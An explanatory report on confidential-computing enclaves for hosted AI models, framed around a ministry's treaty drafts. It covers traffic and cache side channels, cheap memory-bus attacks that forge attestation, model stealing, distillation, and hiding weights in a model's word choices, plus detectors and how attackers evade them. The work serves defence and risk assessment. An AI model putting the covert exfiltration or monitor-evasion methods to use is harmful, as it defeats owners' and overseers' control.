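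A host watching the ministry has a much easier task than someone searching the traffic of a whole country. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, one of the more resistant models, a classifier set to find half of the target conversations would also flag about 2.5 per cent of the others. If only one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic, almost every flag is wrong. But if one in ten of the ministry's queries is about the fisheries treaty, and a classifier for that topic works equally well, it would correctly flag five queries in 100 and wrongly flag about two. The host could also train the classifier in advance by asking the same model its own questions about fishing quotas. But the ministry's other queries would probably resemble the treaty ones more than random internet questions do, which would make the classifier less accurate.

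McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, using a score on which a perfect classifier gets 100 per cent:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These figures come from GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Grouping tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text, and McDonald and Bar Or think this probably makes the attack impractical with current methods. That may be true for an observer looking for one conversation in 10,000, but the ministry should not assume it is true for a host that watches only the ministry.

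The ministry could protect itself better by giving up the word-by-word display. The enclave would finish the answer, pad it to a standard size and send it all at once, so the lawyers would wait longer to start reading. The host could still see the total time each answer took, and McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier research in which this revealed the language a model was translating into. If the ministry suddenly began translating into the neighbour's language, the host could guess that it was about to send a proposal. The enclave could hide the timing too by releasing answers only at fixed intervals, which would add further delay.

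### When customers share a cache

Other customers may also learn parts of a prompt by timing the service's responses. Models take time to process a long prompt, so many services cache the intermediate results. If another prompt begins with the same text, the service reuses those results and answers sooner. *Spill The Beans* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers used these timing differences to reconstruct parts of other people's prompts.

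Suppose the neighbour's foreign ministry uses the same service. It has its own copy of the latest joint draft, so it sends the draft to the model and times the answer. A fast answer suggests that somebody has recently sent the same text, and few people outside the two delegations have it. The neighbour could then add a sentence it expects the other ministry to propose and time the answer again. On services that also reuse results for prompts with similar meanings, the neighbour would not have to guess the exact words.

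The remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. The ministry's lawyers could still share one, so they would keep most of the benefit when they ask many questions about the same draft. The host would lose a little efficiency, because it could no longer reuse work on text that many customers send. The ministry's auditors can check the loader's code to confirm that the caches are separate.

### A surge before a summit

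Even with all these defences, the host still has a record of who connected, when, and how much computing they used. It needs some of this information to run the service and bill for it. The following invented record covers the days before a Monday summit on the fisheries treaty. The ministry normally sends about 40 requests a day.

| Day | Requests | Other signs | What the host might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
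| Tuesday | 45 | One very long upload in the evening | A new draft has arrived |
| Wednesday | 210 | Uploads of nearly the same length all day | The lawyers are going through it |
| Thursday | 240 | Activity until two in the morning; the finance ministry joins in | There is a problem, and it involves money |
| Friday | 60 | Short questions, long answers | Staff are writing briefings |
| Saturday | 0 | None | The delegation has settled its position |

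Each inference could be wrong. Thursday's late night, for example, might have been about an unrelated consular emergency. But an intelligence service would compare the record with the public calendar, earlier negotiating rounds and whatever else it knows. Without reading any of the drafts, it could tell the neighbour on Saturday that the ministry had probably stopped revising its position, and the neighbour could then hold back a concession it had planned to offer.

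The ministry can hide the surge from outsiders on the network by sending a constant stream of encrypted data, with meaningless bytes filling the gaps between real messages. McDonald and Bar Or describe this as strong protection that uses a lot of bandwidth and adds delay. Those are serious drawbacks for a company with millions of users, but the bandwidth is trivial for one ministry. A stream of 20 kilobytes a second uses about 1.7 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a 200-kilobyte draft would take ten seconds to send.

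Hiding the surge from the host takes much more computation. The host can see encrypted commands passing between the CPU and the GPU, so it knows when the model is working. The ministry would have to send dummy queries and have the model answer them. To make every day match Thursday, it would need 240 requests a day, six times its normal use. A lower constant rate would take less computation, but real queries would then have to wait in a queue just before the summit, when the lawyers are most rushed.

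Several governments could instead connect through a shared relay, so that the host sees only their combined traffic. The relay's operator would see who was connecting but could not read the encrypted queries. If twelve ministries each sent 40 requests a day and one of them increased to 240, the total would rise from 480 to 680. The host would see the increase but not which ministry caused it, although it might easily guess if the public calendar listed a summit.

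If the ministry or a contractor it trusts runs the machines, local hosting solves this problem more cheaply than dummy queries, because the record of use stays in the country. Under foreign hosting, the ministry could send dummy traffic only in the weeks around important negotiations, but it would have to start the traffic at irregular times, or the host could infer from it that something was coming.

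## What do attacks by someone holding the machine imply?

A host that can't learn enough from software and network traffic can open the server. The most exposed part is the memory bus, the wiring between the CPU and its memory chips. A device called an interposer fits between the two and records or alters the data that passes. The CPU encrypts this data, but within four weeks in the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that extracted information from it with cheap equipment. Companies that relied on enclaves had often argued that this would require a costly laboratory.

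### How encrypted memory gives secrets away

*HyperTheft* could copy neural networks because AMD's chips use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. Intel's server chips have this weakness too.

Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address. Someone watching the bus sometimes sees 8f2c… and sometimes 31d7…. He can't decrypt either, but he can tell when the answer changes. If he ever learns what one answer was, perhaps because he asked the question himself, he can read all the later ones.

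An observer who knows more of the values can build a dictionary of ciphertexts. This works best on data with few possible values, so a treaty draft would be hard to read this way. Cryptographic keys are easier to recover. Programs often process a long secret key in small pieces, each with only a few possible values, and an observer who identifies enough pieces has the key. Anyone with the enclave's private key can decrypt the ministry's draft without finding it on the bus.

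The server chips also do little to detect tampering. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* explains that the encryption has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes of traffic a second, so the vendors left out the checks that would detect whether someone had moved ciphertext or replaced it with an older copy.

Intel's first SGX enclaves were better protected in this respect because their encryption changed with every write, so an attacker could not see when a value repeated. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Intel designed them for desktop computers, to protect content such as films from the computer's owner, so the expected attacker was the person holding the machine. Sakurai (2026) says in *TEE Anchor* that Intel discontinued this version partly because of its performance. The server version had to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes,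 and Intel gave up the stronger encryption to make that possible.

### Three attacks in four weeks

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Its interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so the attacker can reach memory that the CPU is supposed to block. On Intel's SGX, the researchers could read and change an enclave's data. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they made the chip sign a valid report for a virtual machine they had tampered with. In the ministry's case, the report would show the approved loader while the server ran a different one.

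KU Leuven said the equipment for Battering RAM costs less than 50 euros and that the attack leaves no trace. It named data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as two ways an attacker might get access to a server. The same team published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but Battering RAM worked despite them.

The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads traffic on the bus. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers took less than 45 minutes to extract an SGX machine's attestation key, which signs its reports. They then forged reports to get into test versions of blockchain networks that rely on enclaves to keep transactions private. They told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap and Battering RAM are complementary, since WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly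 breaks integrity.

Both attacks worked only with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Four weeks later, most of the WireTap team published a third attack that worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory and Intel's TDX. A ministry buying a confidential AI service would probably get these newer servers, so it could have dismissed the first two results but not the third.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues monitored the memory bus of servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. They spent under $1,000 on second-hand equipment, and they think a hobbyist could do the same. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000.

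The team extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose status was "UpToDate", the best rating in Intel's attestation. These machines already had every fix, so a stricter rule about updates would not have excluded them. With a stolen key, the team could sign an SGX or TDX report with any contents they chose. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says that one of the forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest level. The essay puts the attack time at about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier puts it at three.

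The attack also defeated NVIDIA's protection without breaking an NVIDIA chip. Gu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a protected virtual machine on the CPU. Software in that virtual machine ties the GPU's report to the CPU's. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's report, they could take a genuine GPU report from a different computer and present it as their own. They ran a chat program for a language model with no enclave protection, and it passed NVIDIA's attestation. A ministry connecting to such a server would see valid reports from both chips while its drafts sat in unprotected memory.

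On AMD's Zen 5, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that a standard encryption library was using inside a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext Hiding did not stop them, because it has no effect on the memory wires. They did this without breaking the cipher or compromising AMD's key management. Automata's guide to SEV-SNP says that defeating the memory encryption requires one or the other, but the guide is describing an attack by the hypervisor.

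| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC |
| Made public | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Systems | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment | Under €50 | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the team obtained | Readable enclave data (Intel); false attestation (AMD) | Attestation key | Attestation keys (Intel); a program's signing keys (AMD) |

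The GPU's own memory has no exposed wires to tap, but it may not be encrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) says Hopper and Blackwell GPUs hold weights in memory as plain text, protected only by access controls. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the Hopper H100 but says the Blackwell B100 encrypts its memory. That paper could not test the B100 because no cloud company offered it in confidential mode at the time. A model owner should ask NVIDIA which is right. An attack like TEE.fail works either way, because it gets the weights' key by forging a report and never needs to open the GPU.

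### What Intel and AMD replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack applies to the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6, but says the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" about such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers the attack out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption with an update.

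AMD sometimes fixes a physical attack that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, describes a different attack that requires physical access and could let someone run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD had already released firmware to fix that flaw in three generations of server chips. But removing the weakness in the memory encryption would take a new chip, because the encryption is built into the processor.

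Newer chips have not yet solved the problem. Intel (2026) describes TDX's stronger integrity mode, the cryptographic one, which stores a checksum beside each piece of memory. Keysight reports that, according to Intel, this mode counters the weakness behind Battering RAM. The checksum reveals changes to memory, but TEE.fail only reads memory, so the mode should not stop it. In September 2026, Sakurai considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix that year. The published attacks covered Intel and AMD CPUs, so they don't show how NVIDIA's own CPUs would fare in its newer rack-sized machines.

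Programs can partly protect themselves. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes a suggestion to store a changing counter beside every piece of data, so that the same value never looks the same twice. The quoted version uses a counter as large as the data it protects, which would double the memory the program needs. That might be acceptable for a few keys. The ministry and the model owner could build this protection into their loader, but only Intel could add it to the Intel-signed program that holds the attestation keys.

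Schneier (2025) rejects the vendors' defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. He writes that the attacks do require physical access, "but that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to ..." The Confidential Computing Consortium's description of the technique partly supports him, because it includes resistance to someone monitoring the wires between components.

The vendors' own documents consistently exclude physical attacks, though. AMD's 2020 paper introducing SEV-SNP already listed them as out of scope. But Wombatech (2025) lists claims by cloud providers, AI companies and even chipmakers that go further than the exclusion allows, and quotes a critic who said it is hard to know what one gets when buying confidential computing in the cloud. A ministry's lawyers should read the exclusion as part of the contract, because the chipmaker has said in writing that it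 does not offer protection from a host that opens the machine's case.

### The Intel key of March 2026

On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security firm Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted Intel's "Global Wrapping Key" for SGX. Despite its name, the key covers much less than every Intel enclave.

Each SGX chip stores its own root keys in encrypted form, and the wrapping key decrypts them. In 2024 the same line of research obtained one machine's encrypted root keys. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* judged them useless to an attacker without the wrapping key, which the 2026 announcement later supplied. Intel (2024) added that breaking the encryption would affect only that machine.

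According to Intel (2026), the problem affects only the Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh platforms, sold as Pentium Silver and as Celeron J and N processors. These are low-cost chips for small computers, and no one would run a frontier model on them. TDX is not affected. Intel also says that the researcher had physical access to the machines, which lacked current fixes and did not use Intel's recommended settings.

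Unmitigated Risk calls the flaw unpatchable because the keys are in the hardware. Intel plans to update its attestation service to cite a security advisory for these chips, which would let a verifier reject them. The ministry would be at risk only if its verifier accepted SGX reports from any Intel chip.

A less publicised result from May 2026 matters more for servers. AMD's signing keys depend on the firmware version, so someone who breaks an old version should not be able to sign as a newer one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret behind these keys from EPYC Milan, the first generation of server chips with SEV-SNP. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including those that fix the flaws they had used. They needed full control of the host's software but did not have to open the server's case.

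AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware released in 2021 fixed that flaw. But the host decides which firmware its server starts with, so it can install an old version, extract the secret, go back to the current version, and sign reports that look up to date. The ministry's verifier can't detect this from the version number, so the ministry should refuse all Milan chips.

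### One stolen key and many forged reports

Each chip has its own attestation key, so stealing a key compromises only that chip's identity. Keysight nevertheless calls the result a "Break Once, Run Everywhere" attack, because a verifier can't tell that a report was signed with a stolen key. The signature on a forged report is mathematically the same as one from an uncompromised machine.

Suppose the host buys one server, extracts its attestation key and stores the server unused. When the ministry's verifier sends a nonce, the host's ordinary computer writes a report containing it. The computer fills in the approved measurements, which are not secret because all the parties had to agree on them and rebuild the loader. It then adds a public key of its own and signs the report with the extracted key. The result for every row of the ministry's policy is "accept", because the certificate chain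 leads to Intel, the nonce is fresh, debug mode is off and the software matches. The ministry's computer then encrypts the draft treaty with the host's public key and sends it.

The same trick works on the owner's key service, which receives a forged report and hands over the key to the weights.

A careful verifier might notice if the same chip seemed to be in several places at once, because the reports or their certificates identify the chip. This would not expose a host with only one customer, since the chip would seem to be in only one place. Verifiers could also accept only chips on a list kept by a trusted organisation. That would shut out a criminal running his own server with a stolen key, but it would not protect the ministry if the host drew up the list.

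A key taken from one machine can also expose data far beyond that machine. The blockchain project Secret Network gave every participating enclave the same master key, so one forged report or broken enclave could expose the private transactions of all its users. An AI service with a thousand servers might likewise give them all the same data key for the weights, in which case the weights would be only as secure as the least secure server.

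### Who can open the machine

The party at risk depends on where the server stands and who runs it.

| Arrangement | Who can open the machine | What they could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosting; the model owner runs the machines | Owner's staff, host country's government | Queries, answers and documents; for the government, also the weights |
| Foreign hosting; a cloud company runs the machines | Company's staff, host country's government | Queries, answers and documents; also the weights |
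| Local hosting; the ministry runs the machines | Ministry's staff, its own country's intelligence service | Weights and architecture |
| Local hosting; a foreign contractor runs the machines | Contractor's staff | Queries, answers and documents; also the weights |
| | Ministry's staff, its own country's intelligence service | Weights and architecture |

The table leaves out what each party already has, because an owner that runs its own machines gains nothing by stealing its own weights, nor does a ministry by reading its own drafts.

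The usual reply to concerns about physical attacks is that data centres are hard to get into, which is a good answer for most customers. The Ritual essay describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical security at Google's sites. It also argues that an interposer attack would be hard to keep secret there, because someone would have to obtain the equipment, get it past the guards, install it in a live server and bring the data out, and any of the people involved could report it. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company will not attack its own data centre because doing so could damage its reputation.

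Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google before moving to Apple, goes further in a passage the essay quotes. She thinks using confidential computing to avoid having to trust the host is a bad idea. In her view, its purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to force the host to hand over customers' data. She also thinks no sensible company would order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business.

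All of this assumes that the guards are on the customer's side. The fisheries ministry fears the host country's government, which may own the building or be able to order the company to let its technicians in. The guards would then admit the attacker, and the potential whistleblowers in the essay's chain would be intelligence officers sworn to keep the work secret. The equipment costs less than one of the ministry's flights to the talks. A state can also take a server from its own data centre for a month, ruin several while practising, and employ people to work on the attack full-time, whereas a thief in somebody else's data centre has only minutes.

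A commercial host in a country with independent courts is a smaller risk, because the government there would need either the company's cooperation or a secret legal order, and the company's staff might refuse or talk. According to the essay, a government would prefer such an order to sending people with interposers. But if the enclave is sound, the company holds nothing readable to hand over, so the order would have to make it attack its own customers' enclaves, which is a bigger demand than a request for records. Glaze's point about cost applies here, and the ministry has to judge how much the neighbour's friends would pay to learn the ministry's final quota.

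*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes using enclaves to check secret software. It concludes that a party with an incentive to cheat should not have physical access to the machine, even if the formal threat model allows it.

Under local hosting, the state using the model has the incentive to attack the machine. When interposer attacks seemed to need $170,000 of equipment and a specialised laboratory, a model owner might have reasoned that a small state would not manage one. At $1,000, every state can manage one, and so can a single ministry employee who wants to sell the weights.

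The weights would also be easy to remove. RAND's limit on outgoing traffic helps only in a data centre that the owner controls. A locally hosted server already has the encrypted file on its disks, in the ministry's building. Anyone there who obtains the key, which may be 32 bytes long, can decrypt the two-trillion-byte file at leisure without sending anything unusual over the network.

RAND requires an enclave at its fourth security level to withstand physical attacks, and Intel and AMD have both said that their enclaves are not designed to do so. On current hardware, an owner that follows RAND's standard should not send the weights of a dangerous model to a foreign ministry's server room, however good the loader is. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* points out that an attacker could also insert an interposer in the supply chain, before the server arrives,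 so both sides have a reason to inspect the server on delivery.

### Recovering after a break

As with CacheWarp, a verifier can often tell from the attestation report whether a machine has the fix for a flaw in its software or firmware. In 2025 AMD made this possible for a weakness Google had found in how AMD's chips accept updates to their internal code. Intel calls the wider process TCB recovery. Intel issues the fix, hosts install it, and Intel's attestation service stops rating machines without it as fully up to date.

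The last step can take months. sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes Intel's response to ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposed the signing keys of SGX machines. Researchers told Intel about it in December 2021, and it became public on 9 August 2022. Intel planned to stop trusting unrepaired machines about seven months later, on 7 March 2023, but then chose an earlier date, 29 November 2022. Many popular servers and desktops would not have the update until January 2023. Intel allowed the delay so that computer makers could distribute the fix, which took them almost two months on average for the six flaws examined in the paper.

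In the meantime, a machine with a publicly known flaw could still produce a valid report. The researchers bought one, joined Secret Network through its normal registration, and extracted the master key to every private transaction since the current network began. They warned the project, which stopped accepting new machines on 4 October, eight weeks after the flaw became public. Secret's developers estimated that about 4 per cent of the machines registered before then were potentially vulnerable.

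The same researchers found that a company may choose to keep trusting machines that Intel's attestation marks as out of date. The maker of PowerDVD, a program for playing films, did so because it could not expect ordinary customers to update their firmware.

The ministry's verifier and the owner's key service can each apply a stricter policy than Intel's, so neither party has to wait for Intel.

None of this works against an interposer, because there is no fix to install and no version number to check. The only remaining defence is to revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has been stolen. Sakurai notes that someone must first report the theft to the vendor, which may take time to act. Verifiers then have to download the updated revocation list. But a state that has extracted a key will not report it, and if KU Leuven is right that such an attack leaves no trace, nobody else will either.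 The host could also buy another server and start again. Intel and AMD could end the problem only by revoking every affected chip, which would shut down most confidential computing in the world.

Some Intel machines have a factory reset that gives them a new identity. This helps a buyer who worries that a previous owner extracted the old keys, but an attacker who still has the machine can repeat the attack.

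### What an attacker can open later

An attacker who registered a vulnerable machine with Secret Network before 4 October could keep the encrypted master key that the network stored on it and break its encryption years later, without contacting the network again. He did not need to understand the flaw before that date. The project planned to change its master key, but a new key protects only new transactions.

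A host could treat the ministry in the same way, since it carries all the encrypted traffic and can record it cheaply. If the enclave used one private key for a year, a single attack in December that exposed the key would let the host decrypt every query recorded since January. The loader can prevent this by creating a new key pair for each session and erasing the private key afterwards. An attack in December would then expose only the sessions in progress. The ministry's auditors should check the source code for this.

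Stealing an attestation key lets the host impersonate an enclave from then on. It doesn't by itself open old sessions, because their private keys are gone. But if the service keeps the delegation's instructions on disk, encrypted under a key that any approved enclave can request, the host can later use a forged attestation report to get that key and open everything it has kept. That is a strong reason for the ministry to keep its files at home and send them again each time.

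The encrypted weights have the same weakness, and it lasts longer. The owner wants to use the same file on many servers for months, so the key must stay available somewhere. A ministry that copies the file when it is first installed can wait for a better attack.

### Weights and queries after a theft

An attacker needs to steal the weights only once. The owner can then change its keys, replace the servers and sue the ministry, but the thief will still have a working copy and can pass it on to people the owner doesn't know. The copy loses commercial value as better models appear, but it remains just as able to help with a cyberattack. That help may matter less if defences improve or other models come to offer the same help.

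An attack that exposes queries reveals more only while it continues. A ministry that suspects its host can immediately stop sending drafts, and the host will learn nothing more. Much of what the host has already read will also become less useful over time. The ministry's final quota is very useful to the neighbour until the treaty is signed, and much less so afterwards. It might still show, in the next round ten years later, how far the ministry tends to retreat from its opening offer.

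Some queries never become safe to expose. If a lawyer attached a report from an official inside the neighbour's government, exposing the name in it could send that official to prison long after the countries had agreed how to divide the fish. The ministry should therefore decide document by document. If it planned to show the neighbour a draft article on Monday, it could send the draft to a foreign-hosted enclave on Friday at little risk, because a host that broke in would see it only a weekend early. It should not send the informant's report to any machine that a foreign government can open.

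## If nobody can read the queries, who stops misuse and copying of the model?

The model owner has its own reasons to be wary of the ministry. If the enclave works, neither the owner nor the host can tell whether the ministry is asking about fishing quotas or about how to break into the neighbour's port authority. They also cannot tell whether it is saving the answers to train its own model.

Ordinary services watch for misuse by reading what customers send. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes language-model classifiers that read prompts and answers and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons. Slower programs then look for misuse the classifiers missed, and Anthropic can use what they find to improve the classifiers. These measures mainly target people with basic technical training who want help with a weapon, and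 a state with its own laboratories would be harder to stop.

Providers also keep records, because a single message may look harmless. A user might ask how a brand of port software checks passwords, then request a program that tries a list of logins, then attach a network map. Only someone who sees all three messages would suspect an attack. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic required businesses to accept 30-day data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

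In their white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the enclave's program should do nothing with the weights or the queries that is "not absolutely required for inference". Taken literally, that rules out a misuse classifier. They never discuss misuse monitoring, but they do call for defences against extracting the weights from the running model.

### Working out a model from its answers

In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a paying customer could calculate part of a commercial model from its replies. The last step of a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score:

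*z* = *Wx*

Here *x* is a list of *h* numbers that the earlier layers produce, *W* is the last layer's table of weights, and *z* is the list of scores. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while *h* is typically a few thousand, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* patterns. An attacker who collects more than *h* lists can find *h* by counting the patterns, and can then reconstruct *W* up to a change of coordinates.

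Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, with hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, for under $20 in queries. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

The attack reached only one layer, and it relied on information about the scores as well as the text. An owner can block it without reading anyone's queries by approving only a loader that returns text without scores.

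### Training a rival on the answers

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it requires only the text of those outputs. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that AI companies routinely distil their own models, and that Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way. Outside researchers also use distillation.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies also thought the Chinese government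 was probably aware of the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

China's embassy had already called a similar White House memo in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters later reported. They have a point, and the American advisory itself describes distillation as legitimate and useful in research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

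The dispute is about whether the companies had permission to use the models this way and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. The April memo, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, alleged that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. If that is right, the companies knew that the American providers would have refused them.

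If the agencies' dates are right, this went on for almost two years on services whose operators could normally keep and read prompts. An article in Just Security argues that the industry's technical defences have proved insufficient and that the US government should use sanctions. A confidential service would make detection even harder. A government could buy access for its ministries and quietly pass it on to a national AI company without proxy accounts, and the host would see only how much text went in and out.

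### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

An attacker could also make the enclave send out the weights themselves. The parties' code review should catch a loader written to do this, but someone might exploit a bug to take over a legitimate loader. An accomplice would then send ordinary questions and collect the weights from the replies.

A service that writes 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends each user about 200 bytes a second. At that rate, one stream would take about 158 years to leak a terabyte of weights. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that an attacker might control 10,000 servers and have each leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights, which would cut the time to 5.8 days.

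An ordinary host could notice replies full of raw weights because they would look like gibberish, but the host of a confidential service can't read the replies. Even a host that can read them might miss a subtler method, which hides the weights in the choice of words. A model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates. If "quota" and "limit" are almost equally likely in a sentence, the subverted loader could choose "quota" to send a 0 and "limit" to send a 1.

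Rinberg and colleagues propose catching this by rerunning a random sample of queries on a trusted server. A number called a seed determines the model's random choice of words, so a trusted server using the same seed should pick the same words. Machines that nobody has tampered with still occasionally pick different words because of tiny rounding differences, and an attacker can hide among those mismatches. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 per cent. At a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a terabyte would take over 200 days instead of about one. The paper is inconsistent about false alarms, giving a rate of under 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another.

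A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), found the detector much less reliable in use. Rinberg and colleagues had left the alarm rule to each operator, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the detector to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. With that rule, it flagged nearly every honest stream of replies and missed an attacker who didn't know the seed. Their own detector, which adds up weak evidence over many replies, caught that attacker after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model, with no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed could do better by changing words only where two candidates were almost tied. On one of the four models, such an attacker sent about one hidden bit every 33 tokens and went unnoticed for all 250 replies in the test.

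| How the loader sends data | A terabyte, one stream | A terabyte, 10,000 streams | A 32-byte key, one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly, 200 bytes a second | 158 years | 5.8 days | Under a second |
| Hidden, one bit per 33 tokens | About 167,000 years | About 17 years | Under three minutes |

The last column is the most worrying for local hosting, where a thief needs only the key to the encrypted file. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that slowing a leak does not protect small secrets.

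Rerunning queries also creates a problem for the ministry. Rinberg and colleagues assume a trusted log of every prompt and reply, which would contain a second copy of the ministry's drafts. The log and the trusted server would each need their own enclave, running code the ministry had approved.

### How far a cap on output helps

A host can limit the total amount of data leaving the enclave without reading any of it, because the host carries the encrypted bytes. Anthropic had put preliminary limits of this kind on its own systems by May 2025. It hoped to eventually tighten them enough that a thief could hardly remove the weights before someone noticed.

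RAND's fourth security level limits a model's output in a year to 5 per cent of the size of its weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second, enough for eight replies at a time around the clock. The cap wouldn't affect the fisheries lawyers, who send at most 240 requests a day. A public service with 10,000 constant streams couldn't operate under it, because it sends 63 terabytes a year. The cap therefore works best on a server used by only one small customer.

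It also conflicts with the constant stream of 20 kilobytes a second that would hide a surge in the ministry's traffic. If the stream ran in both directions, a subverted loader could replace the padding with weights and send out a terabyte in about 19 months. The host couldn't tell the weights from padding, so the owner might reasonably insist on a slower stream.

Such caps do not stop distillation, because a useful set of answers is far smaller than the model. The American agencies are complaining about billions of tokens over almost two years, and 12.5 billion tokens is about fifty gigabytes of text.

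A cap based on one ministry's needs would do more. At 240 answers a day and 500 tokens an answer, the fisheries lawyers would take 23 years to collect a billion tokens. But a government with 10,000 officials who each ask 20 questions a day would collect a billion tokens in ten days of normal work. A cap low enough to prevent that would make the service useless to that government. A developer that wants to copy one narrow skill may also need far fewer tokens.

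### A classifier inside the enclave

One proposed compromise is to put the misuse check inside the enclave. A classifier reads the queries there, and nothing leaves except the kind of result both sides agreed on in advance.

In the most private version, the classifier blocks a request and reports nothing. An ordinary service already uses a variant of this. According to TechDefused's *Anthropic built export controls into the model itself*, Claude Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and frontier model development, and an older, weaker model answers the requests they flag. Anthropic began telling users about the switch after a backlash. A ministry should insist on being told too, or it might unknowingly rely on the weaker model's reading of a treaty article.

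If a system only blocks requests, the model's owner learns nothing about a customer who keeps rewording a request until one version gets through. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests and sends alerts. It uses records that stay on the customer's own machines or that OpenAI stores encrypted with the customer's keys. The customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. By November, OpenAI's documentation listed the system as an option for business customers. Anthropic has promised to let customers keep the required 30 days of data on servers they choose.

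OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention an enclave, so a customer has to trust OpenAI's account of what its software does. The company is working on the idea, though. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, discusses using confidential computing and attestation for safety checks.

Detecting patterns over time also requires retaining some information, as an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) remarks. If the host stored the ministry's query history, it could attack the archive later. The ministry could delete the incriminating parts if it stored the history itself. The enclave could keep a hash of the history and refuse to answer when the ministry's copy doesn't match, but it would then need somewhere safe to keep the hash between restarts.

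### What a flag gives away

| What leaves the enclave | What the owner can do with it | What the host could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Block single requests | Little beyond the traffic it already sees |
| Weekly counts, in broad ranges | Notice persistent attempts, up to a week late | Roughly how often the ministry touches a listed topic |
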